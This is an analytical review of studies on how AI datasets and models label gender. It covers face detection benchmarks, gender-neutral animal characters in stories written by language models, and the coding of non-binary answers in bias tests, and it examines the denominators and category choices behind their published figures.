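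The number of people in a picture also affects the error rate. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which ran the same test on detectors from academic research, points out that MIAP pictures can show larger scenes with several people. The error score covers the whole picture, even though each gender label belongs to one person. Suppose damage makes a detector lose any given face 5% of the time, independently of the others, and the detector never finds faces that aren't there. The count then changes in 5% of damaged copies of a portrait, but in 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of damaged copies of a picture with four faces. If people in the unknown class appear more often in the background of busy scenes, their error rate will be higher even if the detector handles every face equally well.

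Some people in the unknown class would lower its average rate of 19.3%. If the only person in a picture has their back to the camera, a detector will probably find no face in the original or the copies, which counts as a perfect score. Children also lowered the average, since removing people marked "young" raised it to 19.9%. The team had limited each combination of gender and age labels to 1,500 pictures, so the mix in the unknown class also differed from the one in MIAP as a whole.

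Any non-binary people in the class would be too few to affect its failure rate much. If they made up 1% of the adults labelled "unknown", the published rate of 19.9% could mean that the detector failed on every damaged picture of them and 19.1% of those of everyone else in the class, or that it never failed on them and failed on 20.1% of the rest.

The same data would allow a better comparison. MIAP records the size of each box and whether something blocks the view of the person, so researchers could compare boxes labelled feminine, masculine and unknown that are similar in size and visibility. If the gap persisted, it might mean that detectors are less reliable for people whose gender presentation is ambiguous, but it would still not be a finding about gender identity.

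The group's later and larger study, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* by Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), tested six detectors and replaced the face count with a measure of how well the positions of the detected faces match. Its main gender comparison leaves out the third class. Masculine-presenting people had the worse results in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and feminine-presenting people in four. Leaving out the third class avoids a misleading number, but the paper's description of MIAP's "unknown" label is incomplete. It describes the label as being for people on whom reviewers could not decide, and in that passage does not mention the children whom Google relabelled automatically.

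### Offering observers a non-binary option

*FACET*, a dataset by Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) at Meta, contains about 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs, in roles such as nurse, guitarist and backpacker. Trained annotators in six countries could describe a person as having more stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male attributes, or attributes outside the gender binary, an option that MIAP lacks. They could also say they could not tell.

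| Annotators' answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More stereotypically female | 10,000 | 21% |
| More stereotypically male | 33,000 | 67% |
| Outside the gender binary | 95 | 0.2% |
| Unknown | 6,000 | 11% |

All the counts except 95 are rounded. People labelled unknown outnumber those labelled outside the binary by about 63 to one. FACET's unknown share is much lower than MIAP's, but this probably has little to do with the extra option. FACET uses pictures of people in recognisable roles and excludes those with more than five such people, which would remove many of the distant figures found in MIAP's third class.

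Gustafson and colleagues state that nobody can determine gender from an image alone. Yet their table of counts calls the 95 people "non-binary", although the annotators had judged only their appearance. The dataset's own creators thus treated a judgement about appearance as one about gender, which is the mistake a critic of an "androgynous" label in MIAP would predict.

A count like this might reveal little about identity, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 people are non-binary, and that annotators recognise 10% of them as outside the binary but wrongly apply the label to 0.1% of everybody else. They would label 50 non-binary people and about 50 women and men. The total would be close to FACET's actual count of 95, but half the labels would be wrong and 90% of the non-binary people would be in other classes. We can't tell whether FACET's labels are better or worse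 than this, because nobody asked the people in the photographs.

The separate label lets researchers calculate a separate result. Gustafson and colleagues tested a program that finds people in pictures, first by drawing a box around each person and then by tracing their outline. They counted a person as found if the overlap between the program's shape and the annotators' shape was at least 75% of the total area the two shapes covered.

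| Share of people found | Box | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| More stereotypically male | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| More stereotypically female | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Outside the gender binary | 88.0% | 74.0% |

The program drew boxes around people in the smallest group as accurately as around people in any other, but it was 9 to 11 points worse at tracing their outlines. Merging the group with the 6,000 people in the unknown category would have hidden this gap. The gap is still weak evidence of a real disparity, because even with all 95 people, the margin of error on the group's 74% score would be about 9 points either way. The group may also have been smaller, since the test covered only people whose outlines annotators had checked.

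Gustafson and colleagues weighed this loss of precision against wider representation when they chose the labels. They acknowledge that their choice still risks erasing genders that the categories do not identify.

#### How the answer options change the answers

Two experiments in Stockholm tested how the available answers affect observers' judgements of gender. In the second, which had 100 participants, some could choose "other" or "I don't know" as well as "woman" or "man", and over half of this group used the two extra options. Other participants wrote answers in their own words, and only two of them wrote anything other than woman or man.

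The wording of the form can therefore change how many people an observer places outside the two main classes, even if the observer sees the same thing. Most participants did not volunteer a third answer, but many chose one from a list. It is hard to say which format better reflects what they perceived, because people may not bother to write their doubts in a blank field, and a printed option may suggest an answer they would not have thought of.

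So the size of a third class in an image dataset partly reflects the design of the form. Annotators may label few people "outside the binary" because they rarely think in those terms, or label more because the instructions encourage them to. Neither count estimates how many of the people pictured are non-binary. "I don't know" records the observer's uncertainty, and someone who confidently answers "woman" may be looking at a non-binary person. The experiment measured how people categorise others, so it cannot show whether any of their answers were correct.

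#### A model as the observer

The observer can also be a program. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had five image generators produce about 3.2 million pictures from prompts that did not specify a gender, such as "a person working as" followed by an occupation. One program found the people in each picture, and a second, the image-and-text model InternVL2-8B, labelled each person as female, male or unclear. The team then calculated the female share of the pictures for each prompt:

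female share = female pictures / (female pictures + male pictures)

This formula excludes unclear cases. The team wrote that they kept to women and men because image generators do not produce distinct features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender, and because models that label images rarely include it as an option.

They checked the second reason by repeating the labelling with "nonbinary" as a fourth answer. InternVL2-8B gave that answer for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. The team correctly concluded that this was too few for a meaningful analysis, but the low count has at least two possible explanations, and the count alone cannot distinguish them. The generators may rarely produce people who look androgynous, or the labelling model may rarely choose "nonbinary" whatever the image shows. The team had tested the model on 229 photographs that each showed one person,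 and its perceived-gender labels matched those of human annotators in 228 cases. That test did not offer "nonbinary" as an answer, so it does not show how well the model would use that label.

The team also checked whether the unclear class included non-binary people. They had discarded 302,829 pictures, about 9% of the total, because the model could not identify anyone's gender in them. A sample of these contained blurred or tiny figures, people in shade, isolated body parts, infants and non-human creatures. The team reported no evidence of images showing non-binary gender.

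The sample is good evidence of what the unclear class contains, and it closely resembles MIAP's unknown class. The conclusion about non-binary people is less secure because the paper does not explain what such evidence would look like. Non-binary people have no common appearance that an inspector could search for. These pictures also do not show real people, so there is no identity for an observer to discover or miss. At most, the study could measure how often generated figures look androgynous to a particular observer. A researcher could do that by asking human annotators directly about androgyny, without naming an identity.

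### Asking the people in the pictures

The alternative is to ask the people in the photographs. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) approximated this with 2,450 Instagram photographs that people had posted with hashtags such as #woman, #transman and #nonbinary. It compared the hashtags with labels from commercial image analysis services. On average, the labels matched the hashtags for about 98% of women and men, 87% of trans women and 71% of trans men. The labels were never right for people who used #nonbinary, #agender or #genderqueer, because the services could return only female or male.

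That last result follows from the design of the services and would be the same for any set of photographs. If observers had labelled the photographs as feminine or masculine, many of the services' answers for non-binary people would have matched those labels and counted as correct. Because the hashtags provide self-reported gender, these answers can be recognised as misgendering. A hashtag is weaker evidence than a direct answer, since people also choose tags to reach an audience, but it comes from the person who posted the picture.

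Facebook went further with Casual Conversations, the dataset of actors in the 2021 face detection study, and asked the roughly 3,000 participants for their gender. Two chose "other" and 62 did not answer. Dooley and colleagues calculated an error rate of 4.9% for the two who chose "other", compared with 8.9% for women and 9.6% for men. The rate for all 64 together was 8.8%. If each person contributed a similar number of pictures, the 62 who did not answer must have had a rate of about 8.9%, so the combined rate reflects almost only their results.

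In this dataset, the people who reported another gender had the lowest error rate of any group, while in MIAP the unknown class had the highest. Neither result justifies a conclusion about how well face detectors work on non-binary people. The MIAP figure describes people whom observers could not classify, and the other is based on two people, whose faces may just have been easy to detect.

Combining the 64 people with "other" or missing gender into one class also produced a result that could be mistaken for a finding about gender minorities, although 62 of them had only left a question blank. The paper reports that most differences between groups shrank in dim light, but that the difference between women and this merged group grew. The odds of an error for the merged group were 1.053 times those for women in bright light and 1.145 times in dim light.

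The same paper found that Amazon's service got people's gender wrong in 9.1% of clean pictures and 21.6% of damaged ones. The researchers excluded the 64 people because the service could answer only male or female. Those who gave no answer had to be excluded because there was nothing to compare the service's answer with. The service was certain to be wrong about the two who chose "other", so excluding them kept those errors out of the published rate.

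Researchers can also leave out self-reported data for practical reasons. When Dooley and colleagues moved on to academic detectors, they left out Casual Conversations, the only one of their four datasets in which people had stated their own gender, because its licence might have forbidden them to alter the pictures. They did use it in the 2022 study that followed, but wrote that third-party reviewers had supplied the gender labels "in all cases", although their own description of the dataset says that participants identified themselves. Once both types of label are in a column called "gender", even people who know the data well can lose track of the difference.

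Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a more recent attempt to collect this information with participants' consent. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with their self-reported pronouns, age and ancestry, and descriptions of visible features such as hair. The researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she" and traced this to a greater variety of hairstyles. They could separate what participants reported about themselves from what a camera recorded, whereas MIAP's "unknown" makes a person's visibility part of the gender label.

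Pronouns are still not the same as gender identity. A comparison by pronoun would group a non-binary participant who uses only "she" with the women, unless the researchers had also asked about gender.

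## Characters in AI-written animal stories

An observer may get the gender of a person in a photograph wrong, but a talking bear in an AI-written story has no gender beyond what the text gives it. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, examined 23,800 such stories from six language models. The animal had no gender in more than half of them. Most of the others had a male animal, and about one story in 46 had a female one.

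Finkley and colleagues argue that this kind of neutral wording contributes to erasure, which roughly means making a group less visible. Their argument also concerns non-binary people, but women are the group most clearly missing from their results.

The researchers chose animals because children's books are full of them and because earlier research had found a stronger male bias among animal characters than among human ones. They also guessed that AI developers had paid less attention to stereotypes about bears than to those about doctors and flight attendants.

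### The prompt and the four labels

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.1 and OLMo3 7B Instruct. Each had to complete a story in up to three sentences, starting from this line: "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, ..." The bear refers to itself as "I", so the prompt doesn't indicate its gender.

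The other animals were a bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit, and the other places were a farm, a kitchen and a store. The team ran each combination of animal and place 50 times at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), or two for Claude. That made 4,200 stories per model, or 2,800 for Claude.

The label depends on the pronouns the story uses for the animal: "she" is feminine, "he" is masculine, and "it" and "they" are both neutral. If the story uses no pronoun and just repeats "the bear", the label is "animal name".

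A story may also contain pronouns that don't refer to the animal, such as "she" for a farmer or "it" for a jar of honey. The team therefore used FastCoref, a program that identifies which words in a text refer to the same character, and counted only the pronouns it linked to the animal.

To check the program, they labelled 200 stories by hand and compared its labels with theirs using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For each label, precision is the share of stories given the label that should have it, and recall is the share of stories that should have the label that were given it.

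F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The mean F1 across the four labels was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The feminine label had the lowest F1, at 0.89. The program found every feminine character in the sample (a recall of 1.00), but a fifth of the characters it labelled feminine were neutral or had no pronoun (a precision of 0.80).

The team reviewed the stories labelled neutral or animal name by hand, but they describe no such review of the feminine ones. If a fifth of the feminine labels were wrong throughout, the true count of feminine characters would be about 410 rather than 513, or 1.7% of all stories instead of 2.2%. That estimate rests on a small sample, but the error would mean that female characters are even rarer than reported.

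### What the neutral labels combine

Across all six models, 40.6% of the characters were masculine, 38.2% were neutral, 19% had only the animal's name and 2.2% were feminine.

The neutral label combines "it", which people normally use for animals and objects, with "they", which may be a non-binary person's pronoun. This loses almost no information about the models' stories, because nearly every neutral character was called "it" and only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal.

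Some of the paper's analyses also merge the neutral and animal name categories into a single third class, which contains 57.2% of the characters. In one OLMo3 story a pig arrives at the river and "it" gazes at the water, and in another "the pig" sees some frogs. Finkley and colleagues think the two stories handle the pig's gender in much the same way, so they report a merged figure. They also report separate figures because they think "it" may be a more deliberate choice and may make the character seem more like an object.

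The separate figures show a difference between the models that the merged figure hides. OLMo3 most often repeated the animal's name (46.6% of stories, against 38.6% with a neutral pronoun), while Mistral most often used "it" (52.2%, against 19.7% with the name alone). Readers can still see this difference because the categories were merged only at the analysis stage.

None of the four labels is for characters described as non-binary. Under the pronoun rules, a non-binary bear would be labelled feminine if the story called it "she", and "animal name" if the story used no pronoun. In a press release from the University of Washington (2026), Finkley said that the models' neutrality had erased "all non-masculine identities", citing the rarity of "they". For non-binary characters, this claim is inferred from that pronoun alone, because the team did not search for other ways of stating a gender.

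### The effect of the denominator

Feminine characters make up 2.2% of all the stories. But 57.2% of the stories give the animal no gender, and leaving those out raises the feminine share to 2.2 / 42.8, or about 5%. The last column of this table does the same calculation for each model:

| Model | Neutral or animal name | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
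| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All stories | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |

OLMo3 and Claude score similarly on the first measure, with 3.2% and 3.8% feminine characters. On the second, OLMo3 is more than twice as balanced as Claude because it so rarely gave an animal any gender. Mistral ranks last on both measures, with only nine feminine characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats.

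The choice of denominator also affects the comparison with people. The human figures come from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data journalism project that Walsh led. It gave 1,327 people nearly the same opening line, along with a misleading remark about a 1980s study to keep them from thinking about gender. The Pudding reached these readers by email and social media, so they don't represent the general public. Of those who gave their gender, 578 were women, 413 men and 46 non-binary.

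Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine animal. That compares 13.4% with 2.2%, but the people wrote only about the river, and the 2.2% covers all four settings. The paper gives separate figures for the models' 5,950 river stories, which make a fairer match:

| River stories | Neutral or animal name | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
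|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

In this comparison, people created feminine animals 4.8 times as often as the models did. Among gendered characters alone, the feminine share was about three times as high for people. The first ratio compares how often a reader will come across a female animal, while the second compares how often an animal is female if it has a gender. A model that gendered one animal in a hundred, split evenly between masculine and feminine, would score very poorly on the first measure and perfectly on the second.

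A large third class can also make a lack of feminine characters hard to notice. The models wrote about 11 masculine characters for each feminine one, while people wrote three. But they score almost the same on a common bias measure, the masculine share minus the feminine share, which is 28.8 points for the models and 26.4 for people.

A score that rewards neutrality would even rank the models above people. Mousavian and colleagues' fairness score for search results adds credit for neutral items and subtracts the gap between male and female items. If we use shares of stories instead of search exposure and weight both parts equally, the models score 0.18 and people score 0.10.

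### Whether neutral wording pushed out female characters

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley and colleagues write that relying too much on neutrality may make gender bias worse. Their data allow a rough test of this claim.

People gave 53.2% of their river animals a gender, and the models gave 34.4% of theirs one. A quarter of people's gendered animals were feminine, which made 13.4% of all their animals feminine. If the models had kept the same split, about 8.6% of their characters (34.4% × 0.25) would have been feminine, but only 2.8% were. The extra neutral wording could therefore account for the fall from 13.4% to 8.6%, and the rest comes from a stronger preference for "he" in the stories that did assign a gender.

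This calculation assumes that neutral wording replaces "he" and "she" in equal proportion, which may be wrong. In The Pudding's survey, cats and birds were the animals people most often made female when they gave them a gender. The models used neutral wording or the animal's name for 88.6% of cats and 98.7% of birds at the river, compared with 52.7% and 64.2% in the human stories. The third class therefore grew most for the two animals most likely to be female, which is the best evidence for the authors' claim.

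Dogs are evidence against the idea that neutral wording replaced female characters. In the river setting, the models left fewer dogs ungendered than people did (35.9% against 43.3%), yet across all settings only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs were feminine (0.6%, compared with 12.7% in the human stories). Bears were even more lopsided, with 8 feminine characters in 3,400 stories and 62.3% masculine.

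The differences between models don't suggest that neutral wording comes at the expense of female characters either. OLMo3, the most neutral of the six, had the second-highest share of feminine characters, and its ratio of feminine to masculine characters was close to the human one. The two least neutral models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, wrote more male characters instead. Mistral is the exception, and six models are too few to establish a pattern.

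The claim that neutral wording hides the near-absence of female characters is therefore well supported, but the claim that it causes this absence is much weaker and, for dogs, probably false. Finkley and colleagues recommend training models to distribute genders more evenly, not simply to suppress gendered language, which makes sense whether or not neutral wording is a cause. Removing neutral wording without also correcting the preference for "he" would mostly produce more male animals.

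### How readers may take a neutral character

One possible defence of neutral characters is that readers can imagine them however they like. Finkley and colleagues mention authors who reportedly choose animal characters because anyone can identify with them. Readers could then imagine an "it" as a girl, a boy or a non-binary child.

DeLoache, Cassidy and Carpenter (1987), in *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, recorded ten mothers looking at picture books with their small children. The mothers gave a gender to 49 animals whose gender was unclear from the pictures, and they made 46 of them male.

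In a second study, 36 mothers described bears drawn without clothes or other gender cues. The mothers used masculine labels for 51.5% of the bears, feminine labels for 13.5% and neutral labels for 35%. But many of the neutral labels were just "they" for a group of bears. When the researchers removed every "they", the figures were 62% masculine, 16% feminine and 22% neutral. This reduced the neutral share by more than a third but left the feminine share of the gendered labels at 21%.

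DeLoache and colleagues concluded that neutral characters are "counterproductive" because adults are likely to refer to them as male. This conclusion fits their first study better than their second, in which a substantial minority of the labels stayed neutral. The mothers they studied were also describing pictures in their own words, whereas a parent reading an AI-written story aloud will find "it" already on the page.

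In *Kids and Girls*, Leshin, Benitez and colleagues (2025) asked 620 parents to describe photographs of children to their own child. The parents used neutral words like "kid" more for boys than for girls (average scores of 0.28 and 0.21), and gendered words like "girl" or "boy" more for girls. In a second study with a picture book, the pattern reversed for characters who went against a stereotype, such as a girl digging for worms. If children often hear "kid" used for boys, they may come to picture a boy when they hear it, but the researchers did not test this.

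For *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) had AI tools write 198 love stories about two people whose gender the prompt left open. Only one was definitely about a queer couple. In 20 others, one or both characters had no gendered pronoun. Gillespie coded these separately, as "presumably straight", but argued that such ambiguity "does no real political work", because a group gains visibility only when a story clearly shows someone who belongs to it. This argument does not depend on what readers assume.

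By that standard, a gender-neutral bear doesn't make women, men or non-binary people more visible, so the complaint about unequal treatment still depends on the other 42.8% of the stories. Finkley and colleagues leave the effect on readers to future research.

### Human characters and longer stories

The models' stories averaged about 44 tokens (words or pieces of words), and The Pudding suggests that neutrality is easier to maintain in a short text. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* gives some support for this. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) had five models write nearly 150,000 simple children's stories, of which only 127 contained none of the 14,255 gendered names and words in their search. The two studies measure different things, since a single "mother" is enough to make a story count as gendered in the second. Still, a third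 class that covers 57% of three-sentence completions might be far smaller for complete stories.

Masoudian and colleagues' results also suggest that female characters are more common outside animal stories. When the prompt specified no traits, about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male and 28% were female, a gap of 0.432. In GPT-4o's animal stories, about 7% of the gendered characters were feminine.

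In stories about people at work, the bias is instead toward female characters. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o, for the opening of a story about a character with a given occupation. The models typically made the character female in 65% to more than 80% of stories. Of 106 occupations, 35 had at least 80% female characters, and only five had at least 80% male characters.

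Two features of that study left little room for a third class. The prompt asked for the character's full name, which usually suggests a gender, and the researchers inferred gender from the name. They treated a name as neutral only if its estimated probability of being male or female fell between 49% and 51%, and they excluded neutral names from the analysis. Many names that You and colleagues would have called neutral therefore counted as male or female.

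The near-absence of female animals is thus a result about animals in short English texts, not a general reluctance to write about women. All 23,800 stories come from variations on one sentence. The team did not ask the same models to complete that sentence about a person, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also counted only pronouns, so a "Mr Bear" or a "mother bear" with no pronoun would have the label "animal name".

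### The guess about developers' motives

Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutral wording as a guardrail against gender bias. In the University of Washington press release, Walsh called this "our hypothesis" and pointed out that outsiders can probe most of these models but cannot see inside them. GeekWire (2026) reported the idea as one of the study's findings.

The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Models differ widely in how often they use neutral wording, even within the same company, and Finkley and colleagues take this as a sign that training after the initial learning from text plays a part. But GPT-5.1 used neutral wording much less than the older GPT-4o (33% against 57%), which is odd if OpenAI was relying on it as a safeguard. The hypothesis also seems to conflict with their earlier guess that developers had built no guardrails for animal stories. Both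 could be true if models learned the habit for human characters and it carried over to animals.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the neutral wording is that "it" is the ordinary English pronoun for an animal. People writing without any guardrail used "it" in 17% of The Pudding's stories.

Comparing one model before and after its later training would help to decide between these explanations. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for human characters, but between different models. In stories by GPT-2 XL, which predates most such training, 82% of main characters were male, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly wrote about women. Chen and colleagues suggest that the later training caused the change, but GPT-2 XL is also a much older model, so other differences could be responsible.

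## Non-binary as a midpoint or as a separate group in tests of language models

The labels for AI-written animal stories had no category for non-binary characters, but two 2026 studies of language models gave non-binary people their own code. One averaged that code with the codes for girls and boys, so its results don't show how often the non-binary code was used. The other kept non-binary subjects as a separate group and found that most models judged them more leniently than women or men, although the wording of the sentences may explain part of the difference.

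### A scale from boy to girl

For *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Edoardo Bolzoni and Valerio Capraro asked ten language models to imagine who had written each of a set of phrases. The phrases came in 20 pairs, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" and the same sentence about a Superman action figure. Three of the pairs stated the child's gender, as a check. Each model gave a name, age and gender ten times for each phrase, and the researchers coded girl as 1, boy as 0 and non-binary as 0.5.

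The phrases and the coding come from *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024), along with a measure called the inclusivity index:

I(phrase) = average of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

For the Superman phrase, the stereotypical answer is boy, which counts as 0. If a model answers with seven boys, two girls and one non-binary child, the index is (7 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 0, and one that always gives the opposite gender scores 1. I_M is the average index over the 20 masculine phrases, and I_F is the average over the 20 feminine ones.

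In 2024, all three OpenAI models that Fulgu and Capraro tested had a much higher index for masculine phrases than for feminine ones. GPT-4, for example, scored 0.312 and 0.043. It usually imagined a girl as the child who wanted to be a firefighter, but never a boy as the one who wanted to be a nurse. The 2026 results were mixed:

| Model | I_F | I_M | Girls minus boys (points) | Highest possible non-binary share |
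|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | +23.3 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | +21.0 | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | +4.0 | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | +1.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | +0.5 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | −0.5 | 19% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | −2.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | −25.0 | 25% |
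| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | −27.7 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | −29.8 | 32% |

The first two columns of figures are published, and the last two are derived from them as explained below. Bolzoni and Capraro found a significant difference between I_F and I_M for the top two models and the bottom three. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no longer significant when they left out the phrases that stated a gender.

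#### What an average of 0.5 can mean

Ten non-binary answers to a phrase average 0.5, but so do five girls and five boys, or three girls, three boys and four non-binary children. This ambiguity affects the 2024 results, where GPT-4's average for "I love playing fotbal! Im practicing with my cosin Michael" was exactly 0.5.

Some averages show that a model gave non-binary answers. GPT-4 averaged 0.05 over ten answers for a phrase about a new shirt with cars on it, which is possible only if nine answers were boys and one was non-binary. Any average halfway between two consecutive tenths requires at least one non-binary answer, and GPT-4 had six such averages. Its 40 averages are consistent with between 6 and 86 non-binary answers out of 400. Fulgu and Capraro say only that GPT-4 gave such answers "occasionally" and that GPT-3.5 never did.

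The 2026 paper gives only two averages per model, so the range is wider. Each non-binary answer counts as half a point, so the share of non-binary answers can be at most twice the index. Over both sets of phrases, the limit is I_F + I_M, shown in the last column of the table. For Mistral Small 4, the true share could be anything from about zero to 55%. The share is certain only for Qwen3.6 on masculine phrases, where an index of zero means that every answer was a boy.

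The paper does not report the number of non-binary answers for any model, but its data statement lists a public spreadsheet with "per-phrase" response data. If the spreadsheet records each answer separately, readers can count the 0.5s, because the answers were merged only during analysis. If it gives only one average per phrase, readers can work out only a range for the number, like the one for GPT-4.

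#### What the index still supports

The comparison between girls and boys survives the averaging. Let g, b and n be the shares of girl, boy and non-binary answers to a phrase, which add up to 1. Then:

average = g + 0.5n = 0.5 + (g − b) / 2

The average therefore depends only on the gap between girls and boys. I_M − I_F equals the share of girls minus the share of boys over all 40 phrases, and the table's fourth column was calculated this way. Girls outnumbered boys by 23 points in Mistral Small 4's answers, and boys outnumbered girls by 30 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The paper's main finding, that models lean in opposite directions, holds regardless of how many answers were non-binary.

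The index is a much weaker measure of inclusivity. A model that always answered "non-binary" would score 0.5, the same as a model that chose at random between girl and boy, while one that always reversed the stereotype would score 1. Mistakes can also raise the score. One of the check phrases was by a child who had drawn themselves as a boy, but GPT-3.5 described the child as a girl in nine of its ten answers, which made it look more inclusive. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) use "inclusivity" differently in their Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index, which combines several tests of how models handle both binary and non-binary genders.

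Coding non-binary as 0.5 also assumes that a non-binary child is halfway between a girl and a boy. Some non-binary people may describe themselves that way, but others have no gender, so no point on the scale fits them. Separate percentages for girl, boy and non-binary would have avoided both this assumption and the loss of information.

Bolzoni and Capraro coded transgender writers by their stated gender, so a transgender boy counted as a boy. This is consistent with their definition of gender and avoids treating "transgender" as a third gender, but the index does not show how often models imagined a transgender child. A few replies gave two genders, such as boy and non-binary. They counted each of these replies as two answers, 0 and 0.5, which gave it twice the weight of other replies and did not allow for one child being both.

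In their second experiment, which had no third class, they asked the ten models whether abusing or torturing a woman or a man would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six models rated abuse of a man as more acceptable than abuse of a woman.

### When "non-binary" is a way of not answering

Even an exact count of non-binary answers could be misleading. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) gave six "decision models" the same 40 phrases. These models choose from a fixed list of options, here female, male and non-binary, and give each a probability. Havinga also wrote eight phrases with no gender cue, such as "Today we lerned about volcanos in class".

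For these eight, a model called Jev gave "non-binary" as its top answer 47% of the time, "girl" 40% and "boy" 14%. Havinga then added a fourth option, that the phrase did not reveal the writer's gender, and Jev chose it every time. Most of the earlier "non-binary" answers were probably the closest Jev could get to "unknown" with the original three options. The choice of options also changed the answers of the human observers in Stockholm.

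The wording of the question mattered too. Jev answered "non-binary" 60% of the time when asked to imagine a writer, and 33% when asked who had most likely written the phrase. On the scale from 0 to 1, its average would have been 0.58 for the first wording and 0.68 for the second. Someone who saw only those averages would conclude that the second wording produced somewhat more girls and miss the drop in non-binary answers.

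Bolzoni and Capraro also asked models to imagine a writer, and their prompt offered no way to decline, so some of their 0.5s may mean "unknown". It is hard to guess how many, because they tested chat models, which can express uncertainty in words, and because Jev's pattern was not general. Two of Havinga's other models mostly answered "girl" when forced to choose, and a third split almost evenly between "girl" and "boy". Havinga's eight phrases were also never tested on human readers, who might have found gender cues in them.

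### The same sentence with 27 subjects

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) treated non-binary and unspecified subjects as separate groups from the start. It used 550 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. Half were labelled fair, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", and half unfair, such as a child's claim to deserve a pet "because I am not responsible".

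They then wrote 26 more versions of each sentence by changing its subject. Some versions replaced "I" with "you", "we", "they", "he", "she" or a name. Others added a phrase such as "as a man", "as a woman" or "as a non-binary person". Nine models classified each of the resulting 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair.

The measure of bias was statistical parity difference (SPD), the gap between two groups in how often a model answers "fair":

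SPD(1 → 2) = share judged fair in group 2 − share judged fair in group 1

If a model judged 60% of the sentences about men to be fair and 75% of those about non-binary people, the SPD from men to non-binary people would be +0.15, or 15 percentage points. Because the underlying sentences are the same in both groups, an unbiased model should score close to zero.

Most models favoured non-binary subjects, followed by women and then men. Leaving out Grok 4, whose figures are in doubt, seven of the other eight models judged sentences fair significantly more often when they were about non-binary people than when they were about men. The gap ranged from 9.8 points for GPT-4o mini to 29.5 for LLaMA 8B. Six of the eight favoured non-binary people over women, by 5.2 to 19.0 points, and all eight favoured women over men. The two exceptions to the overall order were small DeepSeek models, the smaller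 of which judged only 52.7% of the sentences correctly, barely better than chance.

#### Leniency and accuracy

A higher share of "fair" verdicts is an improvement only if the claims are fair. Fernandes and colleagues report that most models were less accurate on sentences about non-binary people. Together with the SPD, this shows that the extra "fair" verdicts went to unfair claims.

LLaMA 8B judged sentences about non-binary people fair 19.0 points more often than those about women, but was right 9.3 points less often. Since the dataset labels half the sentences fair and half unfair, these figures imply that the model's "fair" verdicts were about 28 points more frequent for non-binary people on unfair sentences and 10 points more frequent on fair ones. For GPT-4o mini, the same calculation gives about 10 points on unfair sentences and less than one on fair ones, so its apparent favour toward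 non-binary people came almost entirely from judging unfair sentences fair.

#### Problems in the published figures

The paper gives two conflicting explanations of a positive SPD. Its formula subtracts group 1 from group 2, so a positive value means the model favours group 2, but the text below the formula states that it favours group 1. The results follow the formula. The SPD from singular to plural sentences, for instance, is −0.031, which the paper correctly describes as an advantage for the singular. A reader who relied on the text below the formula would wrongly conclude that most models favoured men over non-binary people.

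The figures for Grok 4, the most accurate model, are a more serious problem. The paper reports a gap of 0.190 between non-binary people and women and 0.295 between non-binary people and men, the same two figures it gives for LLaMA 8B. They also don't fit the gap of 0.093 it reports between women and men for Grok 4, because 0.190 + 0.093 is 0.283, not 0.295.

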